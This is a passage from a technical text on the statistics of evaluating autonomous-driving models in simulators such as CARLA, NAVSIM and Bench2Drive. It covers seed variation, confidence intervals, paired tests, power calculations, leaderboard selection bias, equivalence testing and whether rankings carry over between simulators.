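Some simulators can repeat a run exactly. Bulat and colleagues tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and confirmed that their setup reproduced a simulation bit for bit. They used one version of the simulator on one type of graphics card, and they never combine results from different versions.

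### The traffic seed

Changing the traffic seed can change which action is correct. In Bulat and colleagues' simulations of left turns through oncoming traffic, short gaps between cars became longer on seeds with congestion. In the same variant, the correct action could therefore be to wait on one seed and to go on another.

The traffic seed may also affect how a model responds to a stationary object. Bulat and colleagues placed 14 different objects at the roadside, one at a time, each sticking out half a metre into the lane and leaving about 8 metres free. TFv6 drove past twelve cleanly on all three traffic seeds, but did not get past the vending machine or the plastic chair on two of the three seeds. With only one seed per object, the test could easily have missed the problem with the chair.

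The traffic may not be the cause of these refusals, because CARLA can give different results even with the same seed. Bulat and colleagues therefore treat every run as an independent draw and combine the results across seeds for each variant. The variation also depends on the driver. In the corridor between parked cars, the rule-based PDM-Lite began to hold back at the same width on all three seeds.

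### Random choices inside the model

Some planners use random numbers. A diffusion planner, for example, starts from random values and gradually refines them into a path, so the same camera images can lead to different paths.

Isaac Sim adds no variation of its own, so any difference between repeated runs must come from the model. Bulat and colleagues tested X-Mobility, a learned navigation model for the warehouse robot, five times at each gap. In the family with pushcarts and pallets, the robot attempted 39 of 40 runs at the eight passable gaps, so at one gap it went ahead four times and held back once. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes a similar case with elevators. The simulated building is deterministic, but the dispatching software uses a partly random search to assign elevators, so the same passengers can get different ones.

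*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares three runs each by two expert drivers, PDM-Lite and Think2Drive, on a route in the CARLA simulator that requires hard braking. PDM-Lite's speed was identical in all three runs, while the speed of Think2Drive, which was trained by reinforcement learning, varied substantially. The simulator was apparently stable on this route, so the variation probably came from Think2Drive. It may have chosen its actions partly at random, or tiny numerical differences in its network may have grown as it drove.

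Researchers can make a model's random choices repeatable by fixing the seed it uses while driving. But a car on the road doesn't draw the same random numbers every time, so a score from one seed reflects only one of the ways the model might drive. Running each scenario with several seeds shows how much the random choices affect the score.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

Training usually starts from partly random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so each training seed leads to different final weights. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

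In *MOVER*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) added a component to a version of BridgeDrive to help it use evidence that changes little from frame to frame, such as a waiting pedestrian. They compared it with two controls and with ResWorld, a different model. One control was the same base model trained further without the component, and the other had the component but gave every part of the scene equal weight. Each model was trained with three random seeds, and each trained version was tested on Bench2Drive's 220 routes. The table gives the driving scores.

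| Training seed | ResWorld | Base model, trained further | Equal weights | MOVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.52 | 95.95 | 96.25 | 96.61 |
| 1 | 87.41 | 95.12 | 95.48 | 95.83 |
| 2 | 89.25 | 95.68 | 96.02 | 97.12 |
| Mean | 88.73 | 95.58 | 95.92 | 96.52 |
| Standard deviation | 1.15 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

On average, MOVER leads the equal-weights control by 0.60 points. If the researchers had trained each model only once, they could have found a lead of 1.64 points (MOVER's seed 2 against the control's seed 1) or a deficit of 0.42 points (MOVER's seed 1 against the control's seed 0). The standard deviations also include some noise from the simulator, because each score comes from one pass over the routes.

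PlanT 2.0's three checkpoints scored 0.56, 0.50 and 0.47 on decision accuracy, Bulat and colleagues' measure of whether a car goes and stops at the right times. TF++ scored 0.49, which is higher than one checkpoint and lower than the other two.

Gao and colleagues trained Lao Siji with three seeds and got average AlpaSim scores of 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902, which have a standard deviation of 0.005. They estimated a larger standard deviation over training seeds, 0.009, from 34 test results of development versions. Three seeds therefore give only a rough idea of how much a model's scores vary.

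Retraining a model with a new seed also doesn't repeat every step that produced it. Lao Siji was trained partly on situations that its earlier versions had reached in the simulator, so Gao and colleagues built the whole sequence of versions a second time. The two builds averaged 0.914 and 0.907.

Training seeds matter much less in some tests. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang et al., 2026) describes a planner that generates 64 candidate paths and picks the one with the highest predicted score. On NAVSIM, versions trained with three different seeds scored 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492, a spread of less than 0.02 points. NAVSIM averages over 12,146 scenes and evaluates only one plan in each, so small differences between checkpoints can't build up as the car drives.

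Results may vary more between training runs on a harder test. *VLG-Drive* (2026) reports three training runs for each of three versions of a planner that combines a vision-language model with a network that estimates 3D geometry. The standard deviations were between 0.07 and 0.16 points on NAVSIM's standard test, and between 0.23 and 1.06 on NavHard, a smaller set of difficult scenes. The main results for the full version and its closest rival come from the first training run of each, where the full version led by 3.35 points on NavHard. Its average lead over all three runs was 2.03 points.

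### Why repeatable scores aren't general

*SUV* (2026), which presents a planner based on video generation, reports a score of 90.84 on NAVSIM in all six repeated evaluations with the same weights and the same seed for the model's random choices. This is useful for checking that the software works consistently, but it can't show how the model would do on other scenes.

Individual scene scores had a standard deviation of 17.84. If the 12,146 scenes were an independent random sample, the standard error of the average would be $17.84/\sqrt{12{,}146}$, or 0.16 points, more than ten times the spread across CLOVER's three training seeds. With only 220 scenes, it would be 1.2 points, even if every repeat gave the same average. The real uncertainty is larger because many scenes come from the same drives and resemble each other. These estimates also apply only to scenes of the same kinds, and a city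 with different roads could change the score by much more.

### More scenarios or more repeats?

Suppose a suite has $I$ scenarios, and we test $S$ training seeds of a model, each with $R$ runs per scenario. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average score is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{scenario}}^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{training}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{I\,S\,R}$$

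Here $\sigma_{\text{scenario}}$ is how much the model's expected score differs between scenarios, and $\sigma_{\text{training}}$ is how much its overall average differs between training seeds. The last term combines variation from the simulator, the traffic seed and the model's random choices. A training seed may also improve a model in some scenarios and harm it in others. The formula omits this effect, which adds a term that shrinks as $I \times S$ grows.

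More repeats reduce only the last term. An example could use a scenario standard deviation of 18 points, close to the value in *SUV*, and a training standard deviation of 0.5 points, similar to those in the MOVER table. For single runs, it could use 11 points, about the standard deviation if scores of 53.7 and 32.2 were equally likely. These numbers come from different tests, so the example only illustrates the method.

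| Plan | Runs | Scenario term | Training term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios, one run each | 100 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 2.17 |
| 100 scenarios, three runs each | 300 | 3.24 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.97 |
| 100 scenarios, three training seeds | 300 | 3.24 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 1.93 |
| 300 scenarios, one run each | 300 | 1.08 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.32 |

Tripling the number of runs reduces the standard error by 9% if the same scenarios are repeated and by 39% if new ones are added. Even with unlimited repeats of the 100 scenarios, the standard error would stay at 1.87 points. Ignoring the training term, 300 runs on 100 scenarios give about the same precision as 122 runs that each use a different scenario. The same calculation would apply to Fail2Drive's 300 runs if its results varied in these proportions.

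Repeating scenarios is more useful when they are borderline for the model. If the model always passes half of them and always fails the rest, repeats add no information. If it has a 50% chance of passing each one, a repeat is as useful as a new scenario.

Repeats also help if we only want to know how a model does on these particular scenarios. The scenario term then disappears, and in the example, running each scenario three times instead of once reduces the standard error from 1.21 to 0.81. A developer who wants to know why a model fails in one scenario also needs repeats, because a single run can't show whether the failure is consistent or occasional.

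In very large test suites, variance between training runs can matter most. With NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes, the variance from the choice of scenes is only 0.026. The least stable model version in *VLG-Drive* has a training variance of about the same size, so adding a second training seed would reduce its total variance more than adding several thousand scenes.

Each kind of repetition also takes a different amount of computing time. Training CLOVER takes four to five days on four high-end graphics cards, while Lao Siji's final training stage takes about an hour on one. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics card to run their driving systems on every variant with three traffic seeds.

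### Sharing random seeds between models

Evaluators can also reduce noise by giving both models the same random seeds. If a seed produces unusually heavy traffic, both models drive in it, and part of its effect cancels out when we subtract one score from the other. As with a scenario and its changed copy, the noise falls more when the correlation $\rho$ is higher, here between the two models' scores on the same seeds. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) shows that if both models' scores have equal variance, sharing seeds reduces noise as much as multiplying the number of runs by $1/(1-\rho)$. This factor is 5 at a correlation of 0.8, but only 1.25 at 0.2.

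Sharma's evidence comes from an economic simulator, in which a learned government policy ran with and without a basic income on the same 22 seeds. The correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

In the MOVER experiment, which is closer to driving, the models shared training seeds and simulator conditions, and all four did worst on seed 1. Across the three seeds, the correlation between the scores of MOVER and the equal-weights control is about 0.77, though three seeds are too few to estimate a correlation well. The standard deviation of the difference between their scores is 0.43 points, and it would have been 0.76 if the scores had been independent.

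MOVER and its control are variants of the same model and probably drive alike. Sharing seeds helps less when two models act differently. If both cars start in identical traffic and only one brakes, the car behind it has to react, and the traffic in the two runs is no longer the same. If the simulator draws all its random numbers from one sequence, a single extra decision by one vehicle also changes which numbers every other vehicle receives afterwards. In Safe2Drive's scenario with the child, TFv6 and SimLingo were already driving at different speeds when the child came into view.

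Giving each simulated vehicle its own sequence of random numbers removes the second problem, although vehicles still react to the ego vehicle. Short scenarios also help because the vehicles have less time to diverge.

Sharma warns that a negative correlation between two models' scores makes shared seeds worse than independent ones. This could happen in driving if dense traffic lowered a cautious car's score by blocking it but raised a reckless car's score by forcing it to slow down. Evaluators should therefore estimate the correlation from their own results before relying on shared seeds to reduce the number of runs.

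## When is a difference between models real, and when does it matter?

Running models on the same scenarios with the same seeds removes some noise, but the remaining noise can still make two equally good models score differently. On Safe2Drive, TFv6 collided in 43 of 100 runs and SimLingo in 45, a gap few people would trust. Their success rates, 37% and 48%, are harder to judge by eye. A statistical test can show whether chance could easily have produced a gap that large, but not whether the gap is large enough to affect a decision.

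### How far a measured rate can be from the true rate

A failure rate from 100 runs estimates the model's true failure rate, which is the rate it would have over endless scenarios of the same kinds. A 95% confidence interval is a range of plausible values for that true rate. If we repeated the test many times with new scenarios and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

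For a measured rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent runs, the simplest interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

TFv6's collision rate of 43% has an interval from 33% to 53%. The formula works badly with few runs or with rates near 0% or 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for general-purpose robots, applies it to tests with ten runs per task and gets about ±30 points near a success rate of 50% and ±19 points near 90%. The second interval would extend to 109%, which is impossible. Wilson's interval avoids this:

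$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

The 95% Wilson interval for nine successes in ten runs is 60% to 98%. TFv6 collided in seven of Safe2Drive's ten jaywalking scenarios, which gives an interval of 40% to 89%. Its true collision rate in such scenarios could therefore be below 50%.

A model with no failures still has a confidence interval for its failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So $n$ clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly $3/n$. Lao Siji never spun out in 433 scenes when its hand-written rules were active, but its true rate in such scenes could still be as high as 0.7%. A perfect record on Safe2Drive's 100 scenarios would rule out only collision rates above 3%. The same rule gives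 the 275 million miles for a fleet without a death, which is 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

### Comparing two models on the same routes

When two models drive the same routes, only the routes on which their results differ show which one is better. McNemar's test uses just those routes. Let $b$ be the number of routes on which only model A failed and $c$ the number on which only model B failed. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one is

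$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

(with a maximum of 1). This probability is the p-value. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

Sahu and colleagues report totals for each scenario family, but not which routes each model failed. Even so, no set of route-level results could make the collision gap statistically significant. SimLingo collided on two more routes than TFv6. If those were the only routes on which one model collided and the other didn't, the p-value would be 0.5, the lowest possible for a gap of two. The family totals show that there were more such routes. TFv6 collided more often in both pedestrian families and SimLingo more often in work zones, so there must be at least five routes on which only TFv6 collided and at least seven on which only SimLingo did. The p-value is therefore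 at least 0.77.

An ordinary unpaired test of the success rates, 37% against 48%, gives a p-value of 0.12. The p-value from a paired test depends on how many routes only one of the models completed, and those results are missing.

| Routes only TFv6 completed | Routes only SimLingo completed | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 16 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 31 | 0.16 |
| 37 | 48 | 0.28 |

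If SimLingo completed every route that TFv6 did and 11 more, the evidence that it is better on routes like these is strong. If TFv6 completed eight or more routes that SimLingo didn't, the gap isn't significant. (The last row is the extreme case allowed by the overall totals, and the family totals lower its p-value slightly, to 0.25.) The published percentages are consistent with both cases. A 100-line file listing both models' results on each route would settle the question, so comparisons should publish results for every route.

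Giving each scenario family equal weight makes the collision gap look larger, with rates of 55.3% for TFv6 and 45.1% for SimLingo, but this gap of about 10 points is also unresolved. Its 95% interval is −9 to +29 points if we treat the two models' runs as independent, and would still be about −1 to +21 with the pairing that narrows it most while matching the family totals. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 25 pedestrian scenarios, in which TFv6 collided 16 times and SimLingo 11 times. Even if SimLingo collided only in pedestrian scenarios where TFv6 also did, the models' results would differ in just five of them, giving a p-value of 0.06.

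Other studies report the kind of count that a paired test needs. *DriveTTO* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for a better path near the one a planner proposes. Across NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the program cut the share of scenes with a score of zero from 1.63% to 1.13%. On average, it raised the score above zero in 51% of the scenes that had scored zero. These figures imply that it repaired about 102 scenes and caused about 41 new failures. A split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

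Rates can make differences based on small counts look more convincing than they are. In the MOVER study, Li and colleagues compared their planner with two control versions on nuScenes. Its collision rate was 0.12%, which is 38% lower than the 0.19% of one control, but the counts were 18 and 29 collisions (p = 0.14). The other control had 31 collisions (p = 0.09). They say these tests overstate the evidence, because one planned path can count as a collision at one, two and three seconds ahead, and neighbouring moments come from the same scene. They describe the difference as directional and don't claim an improvement in safety.

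### Resampling whole scenarios

McNemar's test needs one pass-or-fail result per model and route. When each route has several runs, or the result is a score, a bootstrap is more practical. It estimates how much a result would vary by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data:

1. Draw as many scenarios as the suite contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
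2. For each scenario drawn, take all the runs of both models.
3. Calculate the difference between the two models' failure rates.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

The second step matters most, because runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. If the results of two runs of one scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ runs on each of $I$ scenarios are worth about

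$$\frac{I\,m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. Three runs on each of 100 routes are worth 150 runs if the correlation is 0.5, and only 100 if every repeat ends the same way. A bootstrap that drew single runs from the 300 would in that last case give an interval 1.7 times too narrow.

The same problem occurs when several scenes come from one recorded drive. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, calculate intervals by resampling scenes and by resampling whole drives. Rao and colleagues average their results over seeds and then resample 44 whole drives.

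Pairing runs that share a seed can change the conclusion drawn from the same data. When Sharma paired the 44 runs of the simulated economy this way, the effect of a basic income on wealth inequality had an interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to +0.018, which includes zero.

Resampling scenarios can't show how much the results would change with a new training seed. For Lao Siji, Gao and colleagues therefore add a second criterion to their scene-by-scene bootstrap of the differences. They count a difference between average AlpaSim scores as resolved only if it also exceeds 0.020 with three training seeds or 0.034 with one. They derived these thresholds from the spread among development versions. The one-seed threshold is about $\sqrt{3}$ times the three-seed threshold, as we would expect if the noise comes mainly from differences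 between single test results.

Gao and colleagues used the threshold to sort their own design choices into two groups. Removing the training samples that teach the model to correct its steering lowered the score by 0.117. Six other changes to the final training or the speed rules each moved the score by 0.012 or less. Gao and colleagues kept those six components in the released model but do not claim that they help. Without the threshold, a paper could have presented some of them as small improvements.

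Three training seeds are often too few for a firm conclusion. MOVER led its equal-weights control on Bench2Drive in all three pairs of seeds, by 0.60 points on average, but Li and colleagues calculate an interval from −0.47 to +1.67. Three differences give a poor estimate of their own spread, so the standard error has to be multiplied by 4.30 instead of 1.96. A test that uses only the direction of each difference can't reach a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs. If five pairs had the same average and spread, the interval would be about 0.07 to 1.13.

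### How many runs would settle it?

Before a test, developers can calculate how many runs they need. The usual target is an 80% chance of a significant result if the gap is real, a probability that statisticians call power. For two independent sets of runs with true failure rates $p_A$ and $p_B$, the number of runs per model is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

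| Failure rates | Gap | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|
| 43% and 45% | 2 points | 9,700 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1,560 |
| 5% and 10% | 5 points | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 1 point | 2,300 |
| 52% and 63% (the Safe2Drive success gap, as failures) | 11 points | 310 |

Detecting half as large a difference in failure rate between two models takes roughly four times as many runs. A difference of a given size is easier to detect when both failure rates are low, because the results vary less. With Safe2Drive's 100 runs per model and failure rates near 45%, the difference must be about 20 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

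If both models drive the same routes and disagree on a share $\psi$ of them, the number of routes needed is about $7.85\,\psi/(p_A-p_B)^2$. Separating 43% from 45% when the models disagree on 10% of routes would take about 2,000 routes instead of 9,700. That is still nine times as many routes as Bench2Drive has.

A test with too few runs can also overestimate the differences it finds. Suppose one model's true collision rate is 5 percentage points higher than another's, with both near 45%, and each model drives 100 independent runs. Only measured gaps of about 14 points or more are significant, and these occur in roughly one test in nine. Anyone who reports only significant results will therefore report a gap almost three times the true size, or larger.

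### Comparing many models

Comparing every pair of seven models takes $7 \times 6/2 = 21$ tests. If all seven were equally good and the tests were independent, with a threshold of 0.05, the chance of finding at least one false difference would be 66%. The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in six of them, so the chance is lower but still far above 5%.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0024 for 21 tests. Holm's correction protects just as well against false positives and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one test fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Suppose three tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04. Only the first is below Bonferroni's threshold of 0.017.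 Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every test that could have been reported as a main result, including those that found no difference. Sahu and colleagues make 12 comparisons between two models, covering four kinds of event in three kinds of weather. One of the largest gaps is on stormy nights, when SimLingo hit fixed objects on 16 of 33 routes and TFv6 on 7. The paired p-value lies between 0.004 and 0.09, depending on how many of those routes were the same for both models. Bonferroni's threshold for 12 tests is 0.0042, which the storm result would pass only if SimLingo also hit a fixed object on all 7 routes where TFv6 did.

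Zhu and colleagues tested whether driving models that developers had optimised for a benchmark score also drove better, applying Holm's correction within fixed groups of 42, 30 and 24 tests. Their main table marks the changes that fail the paired tests. DiffusionDrive's optimised version gained 0.029 on the original NAVSIM score and 0.003 on the newer version of the score, but only the first gain passed the paired test.

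A ranking does not show these pairwise results. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) describes how to compute an interval for each model's rank, using paired comparisons and Holm's correction. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. In a field of seven, a model with two significantly better rivals and one significantly worse rival has a rank interval of 3 to 6.

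We can apply this roughly to the AlpaSim scores of the seven models that Gao and colleagues tested. Their published paired intervals are about ±0.04, and correcting for 21 pairs would widen them to about ±0.06. If the other pairs have similar intervals, the ranks are as follows.

| Model | Average score | Approximate rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 1 |
| py123d_garage | 0.774 | 2 |
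| openpilot | 0.377 | 3 to 5 |
| DrivoR | 0.349 | 3 to 5 |
| WA-JEPA | 0.331 | 3 to 5 |
| AutoVLA | 0.185 | 6, perhaps 7 |
| UniAD | 0.119 | 7, perhaps 6 |

WA-JEPA, Lao Siji and py123d_garage scored 0.461, 0.460 and 0.457 on HUGSIM. Gao and colleagues put the interval for one test at about ±0.03 and say the three models are not separated, so each could rank anywhere from first to third.

The five planners that Jing and colleagues tested on nuPlan scenes are even harder to rank. In CrashDojo's traffic, they collided in 52 to 66 of 100 runs. The largest gap, between IDM and PDM-Closed, has a p-value of 0.04 if we ignore that the planners drove the same scenes. Because there are ten pairs of planners to compare, the threshold for significance is 0.005. These totals alone don't rule out any rank for any planner, but scene-by-scene results might separate some of them.

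### Neighbours on a leaderboard

The public Bench2Drive leaderboard of Jia and colleagues gives each model one driving score without an uncertainty interval. In June 2026, it listed BridgeDrive at 86.87, HiP-AD at 86.77 and R2SE at 86.28. Running one red light lowers the score on that route by 30 points and the average over all 220 routes by 0.14 points, which is more than BridgeDrive's lead over HiP-AD. One collision with a vehicle and three red-light violations, each on a different route, lower the average by about 0.59 points, which is BridgeDrive's lead over R2SE.

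The MOVER study lists a success rate of 69% for HiP-AD. A successful route scores 100, so the other 31% must average about 57 to produce its overall score. Route scores therefore have a standard deviation of at least 20 points, and the average over 220 routes has a standard error of about 1.3. If two such models had independent results, the 95% interval for the difference between them would be about ±3.7 points. Pairing the results by route would narrow the interval, but nobody outside the teams can calculate by how much from the leaderboard.

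Retraining could reorder the three models even on these same 220 routes. For the four models that Li and colleagues trained with three seeds each, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.40 to 1.15 points. If two models are trained once each, this variation alone gives an interval of ±1.1 to ±3.2 points around the difference between them. The MOVER study also lists a BridgeDrive version trained on PDM-Lite's recordings at 87.99, which is 1.12 points above the board's figure for BridgeDrive. The two figures may refer to different versions, but they differ by more than the scores of BridgeDrive and R2SE do.

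The three models should be ranked as tied. Reliably detecting the 0.49-point gap between HiP-AD and R2SE would take about 13,000 routes if their scores on the same route typically differ by 20 points. The leaderboard can still distinguish models with much larger gaps. TransFuser++, at 84.21, is 24 points ahead of TCP-traj, at 59.90, which is more than noise could plausibly explain.

### Why the winner's score is usually too high

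The top score on a leaderboard is biased upward, as is the best score among several versions that one team tries. Suppose seven models have the same true driving score, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. On average, the highest measured score will be about 1.8 points above the true one. An ordinary confidence interval around the winner's score doesn't correct this bias. Rao and colleagues note that their intervals leave out uncertainty from selection.

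Choosing among training seeds has a similar effect. Reporting only MOVER's best seed would have doubled its lead over the average of the equal-weights control, from 0.60 to 1.20 points. Gao and colleagues used their 433 comparison scenes to choose which version of Lao Siji to submit. A version they later rebuilt from scratch scored within 0.004 of it on those scenes, so luck in that choice probably added little to the submitted version's score. This check doesn't cover the training recipe, which they had selected on the same scenes.

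Ranking models by their best attempt biases the comparison toward lucky runs. In *DrivingBench*, for example, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let general-purpose language models drive a real Toyota Corolla through a course of traffic cones, with a human ready to brake. Each model gets up to three attempts, and the table shows how much of the course it completed.

| Model | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
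|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 49% | 100% | Not needed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 9% | 10% | 45% |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 8% | 11% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The leaderboard ranks models by their best attempt, and readers can switch it to the first attempt. The order is the same either way, but the gaps between models change. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Grok 4.6 by 1 point on first attempts and by 34 points on best attempts. All of a model's attempts take place in one continuous chat, so later attempts can benefit from earlier ones. The best attempt therefore reflects both learning and luck, and three attempts per model aren't enough to separate the two. Ramabadran and colleagues publish every attempt, so readers can at least see how much a model's score depends on a single drive.

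A comparison of failure rates should count every run, because reporting only the best attempt can hide crashes. A car that crashes in half of its runs has an 87.5% chance of at least one clean run in three, so a best-of-three table would usually show it as crash-free.

The cleanest way to remove selection bias is to run the model with the best score again on new scenarios and report only the new result. If there are no new scenarios, evaluators can split the suite before the test, choose the best model on one half and measure its score on the other.

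### Differences too small to matter

With enough runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. In Zhu and colleagues' results on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, optimising a model called Qwen-Drive for its score lowered its rating for driving in the correct direction from 0.996 to 0.995, and this change was significant in the corrected tests. The change is almost certainly real, but few people would choose one model over another because of it.

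A score can also miss a difference that matters. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of planned paths that matched in progress, collisions and comfort, but one path in each pair ran against the direction of traffic, for 8.8 metres on average. The average difference in the original NAVSIM score was only 0.00002. That score gives driving direction no weight, so more runs would not reveal the difference.

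Evaluators therefore need to decide before the test how large a difference would change their decision, because anyone who chooses the figure after seeing the results can pick one that suits them. A developer might replace the current model with a slower, more expensive one only if it prevents at least one collision in every 20 hazardous encounters, so the smallest difference that matters is 5 percentage points. The developer would probably set a lower figure for collisions with pedestrians, since each one does more harm.

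The interval for the difference can then lead to five conclusions. In this table, positive numbers mean that model A fails more often than model B, and the smallest difference that matters is 5 points.

| 95% interval for the difference | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| +6 to +12 | B is safer by an amount that matters |
| +2 to +9 | B is safer, but perhaps not by enough to matter |
| +1 to +4 | B is safer by too little to matter |
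| −3 to +4 | The models are equivalent for this purpose |
| −12 to +16 | The test is too small to tell |

The last row shows the collision gap between SimLingo (A) and TFv6 (B) on Safe2Drive, calculated as if their runs were independent. The test did not detect a difference, but it did not show that the models are equally safe.

*FAST* (2026), a paper on training driving models faster by running many simulations in parallel, treats failing to detect a difference as showing that models are equivalent. It compares models on 14 measures of safety, comfort, rule-following and efficiency, and declares them statistically equivalent if the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. By that rule, TFv6 and SimLingo would also be equivalent in success rate, because the unpaired interval for the difference between 37% and 48% runs from −3 to +25 points. Fewer runs also make a finding of equivalence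 more likely, because they give wider intervals. With ten runs per model, even success rates of 30% and 70% would count as equivalent.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the models differ by at least the margin $\delta$, the smallest difference that matters, and looks for evidence against this. If $\hat d$ is the measured difference and $\text{SE}$ its standard error, the models count as equivalent at the 5% level when

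$$-\delta < \hat d - 1.645\,\text{SE} \quad\text{and}\quad \hat d + 1.645\,\text{SE} < \delta$$

So the whole 90% interval has to lie within the margin. For the Safe2Drive collision gap, that interval is −9.5 to +13.5 points if the runs are independent. The family totals imply that the models disagree on at least 12 routes, and with exactly 12 the interval would still be −3.7 to +7.7 points. Neither interval fits within the 5-point margin.

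In Gao and colleagues' comparison, the two complete builds of Lao Siji differed by 0.007 (95% interval −0.004 to +0.017). This interval lies entirely within their threshold of 0.020, so repeating the procedure gives practically the same model. Their finding that Lao Siji and py123d_garage are level without the hand-written speed rules is weaker, because the interval for that difference extends to +0.058, almost half of the complete system's lead of 0.133.

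Showing that two models are equivalent usually takes more runs than people expect. If both models truly fail 45% of the time, an 80% chance of showing that their failure rates are within 5 percentage points of each other requires about 1,700 independent runs per model. Often a developer only needs to show that a cheaper or faster model is not worse by more than this margin. A non-inferiority test for this checks only one end of the interval and takes about 1,200 runs per model under the same conditions.

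## Does a ranking hold in another simulator or on the road?

With enough runs, evaluators can tell which of two models does better on one suite in one simulator. The order often changes in another simulator, sometimes by far more than chance can explain. Gao and colleagues report scores for seven models on NAVSIM's open-loop test and on three closed-loop simulators that rebuild recorded drives. Each benchmark has its own scale, so only the order within a column is meaningful.

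| Model | NAVSIM (PDM score) | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 0.322 | 24.4 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 0.461 | 36.2 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 0.280 | 13.6 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 0.457 | 55.2 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 0.460 | 49.4 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 0.182 | 11.2 |
| UniAD | No score | 0.119 | 0.327 | 4.6 |

DrivoR leads on NAVSIM but comes fourth or fifth in every closed-loop test. On Odyssey, py123d_garage received target points from the recorded route and beat Lao Siji by 5.8 points. On AlpaSim, it trailed Lao Siji by 0.133.

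A rank correlation summarises how far two orders agree. If $d$ is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings and $n$ is the number of models, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. For the table above, the formula gives these values:

| | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | Odyssey |
|---|---|---|---|
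| NAVSIM (six models) | −0.60 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| AlpaSim | | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| HUGSIM | | | 0.64 |

On average, the closed-loop tests agree with one another better than with NAVSIM, but the correlation between AlpaSim and HUGSIM (0.21) is lower than that between NAVSIM and HUGSIM (0.31). All the values are rough, since about a quarter of random orderings of six models would give a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.60. Leaving out openpilot, which often stalls, raises the correlation between AlpaSim and Odyssey from 0.71 to 0.89. Gao and colleagues did not calculate correlations, because they had so few models and two of the models had been trained in AlpaSim.

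### Does the open-loop order predict the closed-loop order?

Wang and colleagues found much better agreement between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They took both scores for eight methods from published papers. The collision column is the part of the PDM score that measures how often a plan avoids an at-fault collision.

| Method | PDM score (rank) | Collision part | Bench2Drive driving score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
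| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 98.6 | 83.02 (2) |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 98.5 | 89.15 (1) |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 99.5 | 66.77 (5) |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 98.3 | 76.15 (3) |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 98.1 | 73.86 (4) |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 98.5 | 61.71 (6) |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 98.3 | 59.95 (7) |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 97.8 | 45.81 (8) |

The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.90. The older measure, a plan's distance from the human driver's path, had a correlation of only −0.36 with the driving score across seven methods. A useful measure would have a correlation close to −1, because smaller distances are better.

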